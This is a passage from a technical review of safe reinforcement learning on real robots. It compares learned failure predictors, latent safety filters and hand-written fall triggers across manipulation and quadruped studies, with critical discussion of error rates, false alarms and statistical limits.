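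The planner's results appear to contradict those of Thananjeyan and colleagues, who found that planning worked better than a learned recovery policy in a simulated block task. The difference may come from how the learned policies were trained. Recovery RL's policy learned from the critic and inherited its mistakes. FARL's policy starts by imitating demonstrated escapes, while FARL's planner depends on the same world model that predicts failures. If the model wrongly predicts that an action is safe, the planner may choose it.

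Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with three methods that build the limit on failure into training and have no recovery policy. In Bounded Push, the best of them reached a return of 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues reported returns but not failures for this comparison, so we know that these methods damaged the pretrained policy but not whether they made it safer.

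### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues give a theorem to explain why replacing risky actions could help learning as well as safety. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the action is expected to bring than the task policy's average choice in the same state. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The task policy proposes risky actions at least some of the time.
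- In any state, the recovery policy's action is safe with probability at least 1 − ε_rec.
- Safe actions have an advantage at least δ higher than risky ones.

It then gives a lower limit on FARL's improvement in expected reward, ΔJ:

$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}}\;\ge\;\Delta J_{\text{baseline}}+\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{risk}}]\cdot\delta\cdot(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

where p_risk is the chance that the task policy proposes a risky action. The benefit is largest when risky proposals are common, recovery rarely fails, and risky actions cost a lot of reward.

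The assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. If recovery almost always supplies a safe action, and safe actions are better, then replacing risky actions must help. The original version compared safe actions in general with risky ones, so the recovery policy could still pick safe but useless actions. In a later workshop version, Li and colleagues instead compared the recovery policy's safe actions with the task policy's risky ones. This closes the gap, but it assumes even more directly that recovery is good for the task. The assumption about recovery must also hold in every state, including one where the ball is already rolling out of bounds.

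The theorem has no term for errors by the predictor. It assumes that the robot replaces every risky action and no safe ones. A simple extension shows what this leaves out. Suppose the predictor catches a share d of risky actions and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, and that its errors are unrelated to how good the actions are. The change in average advantage is then

$$p_{\text{risk}}\,d\,G-(1-p_{\text{risk}})\,f\,L$$

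where G is the average gain from replacing a risky action and L is the average loss from replacing a safe one. If 5 percent of proposals are risky, a predictor with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05 gives 0.045G − 0.0475L. When G and L are equal, the result is slightly negative, even though the predictor catches 90 percent of risky actions and flags only 5 percent of safe ones. Whether FARL speeds up learning therefore depends on error rates that Li and colleagues did not report for the real arm. The theorem also concerns reward only, so it places no limit on the number of failures.

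### Later evidence from other arms

No one appears to have published an independent hardware replication of FARL by early December 2026, but several later studies are relevant to parts of its design.

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma et al., 2026) tested short-range prediction on a UR7e industrial arm. The policy learned from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and proposed actions in short batches. Before each batch, a world model predicted the resulting camera view, and a separate small network estimated the risk. If the risk was too high, a hand-coded fallback moved the arm back a little. In 60 runs set up to be dangerous, hazards fell from 43 without protection to 6 with it. Two observers counted the hazards from video without knowing which method was running.

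When Shan and colleagues removed the imagined views and kept the rest of the predictor, hazards rose from 6 to 13, so most of the reduction in hazards came from judging the current view and the planned movement. In offline tests, imagining the outcome helped most with slips and drops and less with collisions, which are often already evident from the planned movement. This agrees with FARL's large advantage in simulated soccer.

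Shan and colleagues also measured false alarms, which Li and colleagues did not. The predictor raised 3 false alarms in 60 runs without obstacles, so the true rate could be as high as 12 percent at 95 percent confidence. In simulation, they also rejected the same share of batches at random to test whether the predictor helped only by stopping the robot more often. In cluttered scenes, hazards occurred in 27.5 percent of trials without protection, 25.0 percent with random rejection and 10.0 percent with the predictor. A control like this would have made FARL's ablation more convincing.

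In an ablation, *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a policy inside a video world model, found less benefit from predicting future states. On one simulated task, adding predicted states to the current state and planned actions raised the rate of safe successes only from 48 to 50 percent, and the overall success rate fell from 60 to 58 percent. Errors that build up in the predictions may explain this.

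In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) tested how much the predictor matters when a real robot learns by reinforcement learning. A Franka arm learned to insert a USB connector, with three three-hour sessions for each method. There were 56 unsafe events per session without protection and 35 with an ordinary safety critic. Their own critic also estimates how well its training data support each prediction, and it hands control to the recovery policy when that support is weak. This critic reduced unsafe events to 15 per session with the same recovery policy. Without the uncertainty trigger, the count rose to 32, so most of the improvement over the ordinary critic came from recognising unfamiliar situations.

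Even this predictor detected only 82 percent of failing trajectories under familiar conditions, and 57 percent when the team added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Shithil and Liu argue that world models can be too optimistic in unfamiliar states, but they did not include FARL or any other world-model predictor in their comparison.

A robot with a world model can notice unfamiliar states by comparing each predicted state with what happens next. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses the prediction error to adjust the risk estimate while a simulated Franka arm is running. The unadjusted model put the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the wrong place, even though its training data included 1,286 failed trajectories. With the adjustment, the safety policy took over earlier and the arm failed less often than with the other methods. FARL's frozen world model produces the predictions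 needed for this comparison, but Li and colleagues use them only to estimate risk.

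## Predictors of excessive force, spills and toppling in manipulation

A camera and an object tracker can show whether FARL's arm has pushed an object into a wall. Other manipulation failures are harder to label. Whether a push is too hard depends on what the arm is pushing, and no simple formula describes sweets falling out of a soft bag. So engineers have to choose a force limit, label the failures by hand, or use a proxy for the harm they want to prevent.

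### A force limit for an arm that cannot see

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) adapts Recovery RL for a Franka arm that moves a peg through a maze without a camera. The task is a simplified version of laying cables inside walls. The failure label marks only contact forces above a fixed limit, because the arm has to touch the maze walls to find its way and push loose bolts aside. Zhang and colleagues do not state the limit's value.

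The safety critic receives six force and torque readings and the proposed action, but not the arm's position, so it cannot memorise where the walls are. Each action sets a movement and a stiffness. The arm's controller acts like a spring, pushing harder the further the arm is from its target position. If a wall blocks a 3 cm movement, the largest allowed along one axis, the arm pushes with about 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 at the highest.

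When the critic's score exceeds 0.7, a learned recovery policy takes over. That threshold is surprisingly high for a discount of 0.65. Under the published equation, an action that leads directly to a violation scores 0.65, so an exact critic would never trigger the recovery policy in time. If the code instead attaches the label to the action that causes the violation, that action scores 1 and the one before it scores 0.65, so the recovery policy would be triggered one action before the excessive force. A real critic may trigger it earlier by overestimating the risk.

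The variable stiffness may provide much of the protection. In simulation, a version with variable stiffness and no recovery policy did better overall than versions with a recovery policy and fixed stiffness. The arm with a fixed low stiffness had the fewest violations, but it got stuck at the obstacles.

The task policy was trained under the critic only in simulation. On the real arm, it completed four of five trials and got stuck in the fifth. After retraining in simulation with noisier sensor readings, it completed six of six, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent (95 percent confidence). In a maze of a different shape, the arm never found the exit but stayed below the force limit. Zhang and colleagues do not report false alarms or missed failures on hardware.

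### Staying close to earlier successes

In *LS3*, Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained a da Vinci surgical robot to guide a cable around an obstacle. The failure was still a collision, but the cable bends as it moves, so the robot had to learn how the cable's shape would change. Colour masks in the camera image provided the failure labels. The predictor received an image of the cable's outline, which an encoder compressed to 32 numbers.

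One classifier then estimates the chance of a violation in each predicted state, and another estimates whether the state belongs to a "safe set" of states from which the robot has previously completed the task. At each step, a planner samples 2,000 sequences of five actions and simulates each one 20 times in the learned model. It heavily penalises any sequence that has more than a 20 percent estimated chance of violation at any step or does not end in the safe set. The arm carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then the planner runs again.

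The method has no recovery policy, so the arm carries out one of the sequences even if they all look dangerous. The safe-set threshold starts at 0.8, and if no sequence meets it, the planner lowers it to 0.64, then 0.51, and so on. The requirement is therefore weakest when the robot is furthest from anything it has done successfully.

This robot learned its task on hardware using the predictor. Over three runs per method, it completed the task more often and had fewer violations than it did using Recovery RL or a fixed-penalty method, neither of which learned the task. Wilcox and colleagues show the hardware violation rates only as a plot and do not report false alarms or missed failures.

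Simulations by Wilcox and colleagues show why a low violation count can be misleading. In a task where a robot pushes three blocks without knocking them off a table, their method had violations in 10.7 percent of episodes, compared with 5.4 percent for Recovery RL. But it succeeded in 65 percent of episodes, compared with 47 percent for Recovery RL. The researchers attribute the difference in violations to the less successful robots spending less time near danger.

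### How a latent safety filter predicts a spill

A latent safety filter is meant to detect states in which failure has become unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one for a Franka arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. A world model encodes two camera views and the arm's position as a latent state z. A failure classifier gives each state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if Skittles have spilled.

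The classifier alone would notice a spill only after it happened. The filter therefore also learns a value V, which is the lowest margin the robot will reach in future if it acts as safely as possible:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_{a}V(z')\Big\}$$

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. In an invented example, the bag is upright with a margin of 0.8. Lifting it quickly leads to margins of 0.5 and then −0.6, a spill. Lowering it leads to 0.4 and then 0.3. V is the lowest margin in the best available future, here 0.3, so the robot can still prevent the spill. If the bag is already moving so fast that every action leads to −0.6, V is −0.6, although the current image still looks safe.

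V is therefore a worst-case value, unlike a safety critic's score. Training uses a discount of 0.9999, so a distant failure counts almost as much as a near one. In a simulated test with two standing blocks, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

Reinforcement learning inside the frozen world model produces both V and a recovery policy trained to keep V high. This requires no demonstrations of recovery and no further spills. On the robot, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If V is 0.3 or less in that state, the recovery policy takes over. The threshold would be zero if there were no errors or delays, and the extra margin allows for them.

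The training data consisted of 1,000 random trajectories, 150 safe lifts and 150 spills. One researcher labelled them by hand in about two and a half hours, marking the first frame of each failure and treating every later frame as a failure. This labelling method works for a spill, which the robot cannot undo, but not for excessive force that lasts only briefly.

### The Skittles tests

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on two policies trained to copy human demonstrations. The demonstrator for the weaker policy lifted the bag from its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed, so the policy learned a lift that spills an open bag. It spilled in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. If the filter made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 1 percent of the time. Three of the four spills with the filter lost a single sweet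 each, and the fourth lost 24 percent of the bag's contents.

The stronger policy had learned from safe lifts. It spilled one sweet in 15 trials both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter did not interfere with it. But the study does not report the number of false alarms, or how many of the four spills came from missed failures, late alarms or failed recoveries.

The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed on some M&Ms bags, which are stiffer. With Classic M&Ms, the filter took over before the spill but could not prevent it. The Peanut M&Ms spilled too. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented these bags as similar to the training bag, while the world model did not account for how differently they move.

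### When an unfamiliar future looks safe

A world model predicts a next state even for an action unlike any in its training data, and that state tends to resemble the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the car jumped to a safe position in the next predicted image. The classifier gave that image a positive margin, so the filter would have allowed the drive.

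As in Recovery RL, the recovery policy can inherit the predictor's mistakes, so the filter may replace a risky action with another risky one.

Their solution trains several small networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. The uncertainty u measures how much the networks disagree. If all of them predict the same wide range of outcomes, the result is random but familiar, and u stays low. If each predicts something different, the action is probably unlike the training data. The filter then uses an adjusted margin:

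$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

Here ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose a sideways push on a tower of blocks leads to a predicted state with a margin of 0.6, so the ordinary filter allows the push. If u is 1.4, ε is 1 and κ is 1, the adjusted margin is −0.4. The filter now treats the push as a failure and hands control to the recovery policy, which has also learned to avoid unfamiliar actions. If even the recovery action is too uncertain, a hand-coded fallback can stop the robot and request human help.

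The disagreement must reflect the action as well as the state, because the predicted state may look familiar even when the action is unfamiliar. In a simulated car test, the filter classified 44 percent of unsafe states as safe when its detector judged only the predicted states, and 5 percent when it used disagreement between the networks.

Seo and colleagues set ε using held-out recordings. For their real robot, they used 30 recordings and aimed for at least 90 percent of steps to fall below ε in at least 90 percent of familiar trajectories. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar actions for unfamiliar ones, but not how many failures it misses. The limit is also loose, because a trajectory could meet the target with one or two such mistakes every second if the filter checked every frame from its 15-frame-per-second cameras.

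### The Jenga comparison

Seo and colleagues tested both filters on hardware, with a Franka arm that pulled a block from a Jenga tower and placed it on top. They replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, once with each filter. The tower fell in 41 replays (82 percent) with the ordinary filter and in 4 (8 percent) with the uncertainty penalty. They had given the ordinary filter a higher alarm threshold, 0.2 instead of 0.05, to help it intervene.

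This is strong evidence that the penalty prevents collapses, but the test replayed only known failures, so it could not measure false alarms. The filter intervened more than twice as often with the penalty as without it. Seo and colleagues did not test random interventions at the same rate, a comparison Shan and colleagues made for their predictor. They also do not report how many of the four remaining collapses happened without an alarm.

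Their simulations show that the extra interventions can have drawbacks. The simulated robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, using a policy trained on demonstrations.

| Filter (simulation) | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 4% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 51% | 7% |
| With uncertainty penalty | 15% | 28% |

This policy was less safe with the ordinary filter than with no filter. The filter was trained on data from a different policy, whose failure rate it had reduced from 41 to 30 percent.

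### Failures the cameras cannot see

Disagreement between networks can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but it may not show that a familiar image lacks important information. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a Franka arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A state counted as a failure if a thermal camera measured the wax above 72°C. A filter that used only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also received thermal images lifted the pan in time in every trial.

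In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The camera could detect a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the finger, the model made this error only once. The team recorded the predictions but did not use them to stop the arm, so the test measured missed failures directly.

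Ordinary accuracy can overstate how well a camera-only classifier distinguishes safe frames from unsafe ones. A simple classifier using colour images labelled 87 percent of the wax frames correctly, but its accuracy was only 63 percent when safe and unsafe frames had equal weight. Kim and colleagues made camera-only filters safer by using the other sensors during training and adjusting the alarm threshold, though the filters became more cautious.

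Even when the images contain the necessary information, the encoder may discard it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that an encoder can learn to predict its own next state well while ignoring the features that matter for control. Using failure labels to train the world model, or training a separate encoder on them, could remedy this.

### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

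In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter that switched abruptly to a recovery policy kept a Franka arm from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. One cause was that the failure classifier barely distinguished safer actions from riskier ones until the last moment. A filter that made smoother corrections raised the rate of safe task completion from 38 to 80 percent.

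*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger hardware test of learned corrections, in which a robot hand moved objects such as a lightbulb and a wineglass into 4,800 target poses over 13.3 hours. An object counts as dropped if it is more than 30 cm away, while all targets are within about 20 cm. The learned safety filter adds a correction to the task policy's action, and an adjustable weight sets how cautious the filter is.

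When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the share of targets reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 percent. If both versions had the same number of targets and drops were independent, a difference this large in the filter's favour would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. With only a depth camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. This smaller proportional reduction suggests that poorer sensing limited the protection, as it did with the wax and the rice.

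### Which policies learned under a predictor

| Study | Task policy in the hardware tests | Did it learn under the predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and colleagues | Planner that kept learning on the robot | Yes, on hardware |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, then fixed | Yes, in simulation only |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Human operator, copied demonstrations | No |
| Seo and colleagues | Human operator, replayed recordings | No |
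| Kim and colleagues | Stationary pan, copied demonstrations | No |
| Chuang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, frozen before filter training | No |

When a policy is trained with a failure predictor filtering its actions, it can learn to take actions that the predictor wrongly allows, because training reinforces any allowed action that increases reward. A fixed policy or a replayed recording does not adapt in this way, so the results for Skittles, Jenga and the robot hand provide little evidence about whether those filters would keep working while a task policy was learning.

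Wilcox and colleagues saw this problem in their simulated pushing task. When they set the safe-set threshold too high, performance fell because the planner exploited errors in the safe-set classifier. On the real robot, they retrained the classifiers after every five attempts, which could correct such errors, but they did not report how the classifiers' accuracy changed.

### Force limits and actual damage

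None of these studies trained a model to predict wear or breakage. The spill and drop labels record the unwanted event itself, but force limits and, in FARL, wall contact are only proxies for damage. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) lists limits on peak force, power and energy as common safety constraints, and notes that sudden forces and uncertain friction make these constraints hard to model.

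Engineers can also enforce a force limit without predicting anything. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a UR3e arm learned to assemble an industrial connector under a hand-coded fallback that allows large commands in free space and tightens the limit once the arm touches something. This reduces the risk of destructive contact but does not measure how much damage the permitted forces cause over time.

*Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) comes closer to damage itself by estimating how much of a tool's life each use consumes. It calculates the stresses inside the tool from its shape, its material and the measured forces, then adds up the damage with Miner's rule:

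$$D=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N_i}$$

Here n is the number of load cycles at a given stress, and N is the number that would break the tool at that stress. A tool that would survive 10,000 cycles at a low stress and 1,000 at a higher one has used up 60 percent of its life after 1,000 low-stress cycles and 500 high-stress cycles, even if every cycle stayed below a fixed force limit.

The estimate guides reinforcement learning towards gentler tool use, but it comes from an engineering calculation and does not trigger a handover. A learned predictor of breakage would need examples of worn-out or broken tools, and collecting those on a real robot would destroy many tools.

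## Learned and hand-written fall triggers in quadruped training

Before a four-legged robot falls, its body usually sinks, tilts or moves sideways too fast, and the robot can estimate all three from its sensors. Engineers can therefore write a fall trigger by hand, without the labelled failures that a spill predictor needs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared a hand-written trigger with a learned safety critic on a real Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg robot with 12 motors. The critic interrupted the robot about eleven times as much as the hand-written trigger did.

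### The trigger and the rule for handing control back

On the A1, the recovery policy takes over when the robot crosses any of these limits:

- a body height below 0.2 m or above 0.3 m
- a tilt of more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees) in any direction
- a sideways speed above 0.5 m/s
- a roll rate above 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second

The robot counts as fallen when its body height is below 0.1 m. The trigger checks only the current state and does not predict future states, so its lead time depends on how far its limits are from a fall. If the legs gave way completely at a height of 0.2 m, the body would drop to 0.1 m in about 0.14 seconds. In a sideways fall, the robot would normally cross the tilt or roll-rate limit earlier than that.

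Yang and colleagues based the first version of the limits on the capture point, where a moving robot can step to stop itself. In a simple pendulum model, this point is v√(h/g) away in the direction of motion, where v is the speed, h the body height and g the acceleration due to gravity. They chose limits that kept this distance within 0.1 m. For example, at 0.5 m/s and a height of 0.3 m, the distance is 0.087 m.

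If control returned to the task policy as soon as the robot was back inside the limits, the robot might cross them again immediately, and such rapid switching slows learning. The full method therefore predicts the next few time steps under the task policy before returning control, using a simplified physics model that treats the robot as one rigid body pushed by its feet. Control returns only if none of the predicted states crosses a limit. The default look-ahead in simulation was 10 time steps, or 0.16 seconds.

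As in Recovery RL, the algorithm pairs the outcome with the action that the task policy proposed. Unlike Recovery RL, it also subtracts one unit from the task policy's reward for every step that the recovery policy controls. With this penalty, the task policy learns to stay inside the limits, even where crossing them would have been harmless.

### Results on the real robot

The A1 learned three tasks. The efficient-gait task was to walk using as little energy as possible, the catwalk task was to walk with the left and right feet close together, and the two-leg task was to balance on two diagonally opposite legs. The robot learned the first two from scratch on hardware and started the third with a policy from simulation.

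| Task | Data collection | Total time on the robot | Falls | Steps under recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 94 min | 0 | 20%, falling to near 0% |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 87 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first update |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 115 min | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% |

The paper reports only that there were fewer than five falls in two-leg balance. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the exact number.

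The paper's abstract reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time, but the three data-collection times add up to 102 minutes. Yang and colleagues explain on their project page that the 115 minutes cover two-leg balance alone, including the time the robot spent walking back to its starting position. The total for all three tasks is 296 minutes.

The policies also improved at their tasks. The robot used 34 percent less energy than with its standard trot, and its catwalk was 40.9 percent narrower than its normal stance. In two-leg balance, it made up to four jumps in a row, compared with two before training on hardware.

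The efficient gait and catwalk sessions had no falls, but they were too short to rule out a fairly high fall rate. Assuming a constant rate, the robot could fall as often as once every 15 minutes in efficient gait and once every 10 minutes in the catwalk, at 95 percent confidence. In two-leg balance, it fell about once every seven minutes of data collection.

In that last task, the recovery policy kept control for one second each time it intervened on hardware. When 82.5 percent of steps were under recovery, the task policy ran for an average of only about 0.2 seconds between interventions, and by the end of training it ran for about 0.5 seconds. If the share of steps under recovery stayed between its values at those two points, the recovery policy was in control for 19 to 23 of the 28 minutes. The low number of falls therefore depended heavily on the recovery policy, and the robot had little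 time to practise the task.

### The learned critic on the same robot

Yang and colleagues also ran Recovery RL on the real robot for the first policy update of the catwalk task, which used 10 episodes and 4,000 steps. The robot did not fall with either method. The recovery policy controlled the robot for 75.6 percent of steps with the learned critic and 6.8 percent with the hand-written trigger.

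Ten episodes without a fall are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent per episode, so this test cannot show which trigger was safer. It does suggest that most of the critic's interventions were unnecessary, because the robot also stayed upright with far fewer. A higher alarm threshold would have reduced the interventions, but the team reports results for only one setting. The team also built both systems and may have tuned its own method more carefully.

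A longer comparison of the methods used a simulated Laikago, a heavier robot from the same manufacturer. The table shows averages over five runs of the catwalk task, each with 13,600 episodes.

| Trigger in simulation | Falls | Recovery uses | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, no look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Hand-written, 0.16 s look-ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Hand-written, 0.32 s look-ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
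| Hand-written, 0.16 s look-ahead, tighter limits | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Learned critic | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Training with the critic led to 80 percent more falls than training with the default hand-written trigger, and it used recovery about four times as often. Most of the difference in falls came from the hand-written trigger's look-ahead. Without look-ahead, the hand-written trigger led to 551 falls, which is not clearly better than the critic's 603 given the variation between runs, but it still used recovery less than a quarter as often as the critic.

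A hand-written trigger can also be too cautious. Halving the limits on sideways speed and roll rate cut the reward by more than half, while falls decreased only from 335 to 275, which is within the variation between runs.

### Why a cautious critic can still miss falls

Yang and colleagues attribute the critic's caution to its pretraining in simulation, which used a policy meant to make the robot fall as often as possible. A safety critic's score depends on which policy acts next, so this critic learned how dangerous each state would be if that policy took over. A robot with its feet close together may be stable under a catwalk policy, but the falling policy can tip it over within a few steps. The critic therefore gives the narrow stance a high risk score and stops the robot from practising it.

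This explains the false alarms but not the missed failures. The policy that is best at falling is at least as likely to fall from any state as any other policy, so an exact critic for it could overestimate another policy's risk but never underestimate it. A missed failure therefore requires an error in the critic, which is most likely in states that were rare in its training data. A policy that topples the robot quickly may seldom visit states in which a narrow gait gradually loses balance.

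If a critic scores a safe state as riskier than a dangerous one, no threshold can separate them. In an invented example, the critic interrupts the robot when the score exceeds 0.3. A stable narrow stance scores 0.6 and is interrupted, while a slow sideways drift that ends in a fall scores 0.1 and is missed. Raising the threshold to 0.7 stops the false alarm but still misses the drift, and lowering it to 0.05 catches the drift but interrupts the robot even more often.

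The critic may have raised an alarm before some of its 603 falls. The hand-written trigger without look-ahead had nearly as many falls, although it detected danger differently. Both methods could hand control back too early, and in simulation both used a learned recovery policy that could fail. Yang and colleagues attribute the critic's falls to poor prediction, but they do not report how many happened without an alarm.

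### What the engineers supplied

Yang and colleagues had to test the hand-written trigger on the real A1 robot, running a random policy and adjusting the trigger's limits until they prevented falls. The fall counts cover only the training after these tests. A video on the project page shows that when the limits were too loose in two-leg balance, the recovery policy took over too late to spread the robot's feet. Yang notes that the team also tuned some of the switching settings by trial and error.

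In simulation, the recovery policy was a neural network, but on hardware a model-predictive controller worked better. Such a controller uses a physics model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the start of the plan, then replans. The team tuned it in simulation and suggest that it transferred better because it had fewer settings to get wrong. During recovery, it placed the feet 63 percent further apart than normal.

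A model-predictive controller also ran underneath the task policy. The task policy chose only gait features, such as stepping frequency and the sideways position of the feet, and the controller calculated the motor torques 250 times a second. Exploration therefore meant trying unusual gaits, which is much less likely to cause a fall than sending random commands to the motors.

The look-ahead needed too much computing power for the real robot, so the team switched it off and used the fixed one-second recovery. The simulated results are therefore a poor guide to how many falls the hardware version prevented. On the A1, the trigger, the hand-back rule and the recovery behaviour were all hand-written, and only the task policy was learned.

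The penalty for using recovery also works only if the recovery controller is reliable. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues tested this in simulation in *SafeExplorer* (2026) by adding the penalty to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On a Unitree Go1, where the recovery controller succeeded at least 97 percent of the time, the robot fell 5,410 times during training with the penalty and 17,458 times with plain PPO. On Ant, a simpler four-legged robot whose recovery controller succeeded 70 to 91 percent of the time, the robot fell 55,202 times with the penalty and 37,600 times with plain PPO. A version with Recovery RL's relabelling and no penalty also led to fewer falls than plain PPO on the Go1 and more on Ant.

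Daneshmand and colleagues reduced falls on both robots with a method that imitates the recovery controller only when that controller succeeds. On the Go1, the method had 21 times fewer falls than plain PPO. But the recovery controller also fell while it was learning, and the advantage shrank to 2.8 times when the team included those falls. The team wrote the safe region by hand, so the experiment tested how to learn from recovery, not how to predict a fall.

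### Critics that predict the next half second

Later critics learn from the robot's ordinary attempts instead of using a failure-seeking policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains one on a simulated Unitree Go2. The critic predicts whether the robot will fail within the next H steps, a window that moves forward with every step. Each recorded state is labelled 1 if no failure follows within the window and 0 otherwise. Failures near the end of the window count for less in training because their link to the state is less certain.

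Five networks make the prediction, and the system gives priority to the more pessimistic ones. The critic does not hand control to a recovery policy. It makes a small correction to the proposed action u⁰:

$$u^\star=u^0+\frac{\max(0,\;c-a^\top u^0)}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\sigma^2/\lambda}\;a$$

Here a is the direction in which changing the action raises the safety score fastest, and c is the level the action must reach to count as safe enough. If the proposed action already reaches that level, the correction is zero. σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and λ is a constant. Greater disagreement makes the correction smaller, so the system does not make large changes based on an unreliable estimate.

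Ju, Peters and Arenz compared windows of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, at 50 steps per second. The 25-step (half-second) window gave the best overall results. With a 1-step window, the critic often reacted too late. With a 50-step window, it was harder to train and tended to intervene too much on unfamiliar terrain, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate.

They also rebuilt a version of Meng and colleagues' humanoid fall predictor for the Go2 and compared their critic with it. The robot received random pushes in both tests.

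| Terrain in simulation | Predictor | Missed failures | False alarms | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Receding-horizon critic | 8.0% | 7.4% | 0.60 s |
| Flat | Rebuilt humanoid predictor | 16.8% | 1.6% | 0.24 s |
| Uneven | Receding-horizon critic | 17.6% | 6.1% | 0.50 s |
| Uneven | Rebuilt humanoid predictor | 24.8% | 1.3% | 0.34 s |

The new critic missed fewer failures and gave earlier warnings than the older predictor, but it had nearly five times as many false alarms. Part of this trade-off arises because the team trained the older predictor to recognise only the last 0.1 seconds before a fall.

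The error rates are also hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy. On flat ground, the new critic's error rate is listed as at most 8 percent for both safe and unsafe episodes, which would make its accuracy at least 92 percent, but the paper reports 62 percent. The ranking of the two predictors may still be right, but the percentages are not reliable estimates of how often either one fails.

### Critics that learn what recovery can prevent

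A fall predictor that triggers a recovery policy must estimate whether that policy can still save the robot. In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to make this estimate for a Go2 under strong pulls and pushes. They ran the task policy in simulation and saved the states from the 150 time steps before each failure. They then restarted the simulator from each saved state with the recovery policy in control, and labelled the state by whether the robot recovered. The recovery policy takes over when the critic's estimate drops below 0.9.

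These labels describe the recovery policy the robot will use, not a policy that is trying to fall. However, all the critic's training states came from the run-up to a failure, so the critic had to generalise to normal walking. It seems to have done so, because changing the threshold had little effect under forces below 200 newtons. A critic that raised many false alarms in normal walking would have been more sensitive to the threshold.

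In simulation, this critic also beat a hand-written rule that triggered recovery when the body tipped faster than 1 radian per second. With forces of 300 to 600 newtons, the robot withstood 90.8 percent of disturbances with the critic and 68.4 percent with the rule. Below 300 newtons, it withstood more than 99 percent with either. The rule was a single limit, much simpler than the trigger on the A1, which also checked height, tilt and sideways speed and allowed only half that rate of roll. The result therefore doesn't show that a learned critic would beat a carefully tuned set of limits.

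The recovery policy mattered even more than the trigger. It was trained with a reward for moving the robot's feet towards a capture point adjusted for the external force. When the team replaced this reward with simple penalties for collisions and failures, the success rate under the strongest forces fell from 90.8 to 31.0 percent. So the learned system still relied on a formula from the same theory of balance that Yang and colleagues used to set their limits.

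A person pulled a real Go2 with a rope to try to make it fall. The team recorded five failures for each of two other controllers, at average peak forces of 120 and 194 newtons, and none for their own. They do not report how many times or how hard they pulled the robot when it was running their controller, so the test gives no upper limit on that controller's failure rate. They also did not test the hand-written trigger on hardware.

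Two other systems use learned safety filters on a real Go2. In *MAGICS* (2024), the robot stayed upright for a 25-second test while a person tugged at it with a peak force above 120 newtons. The filter in *Winning a Won Game* (2026) helps the robot jump across a 25 cm gap by adjusting a walking policy's actions. It checks body height, tilt and contact by parts other than the feet, and requires the robot to stay safe after landing. A comparison filter that required only a safe crossing often got the robot to the far side but left it likely to fall there.

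None of these three systems was learning its task on the real robot. The hardware tests show that a learned filter can protect a trained policy from disturbances, but they do not cover the harder case of the A1, whose policy kept changing and deliberately tried new actions.

### A critic that only chooses what to practise

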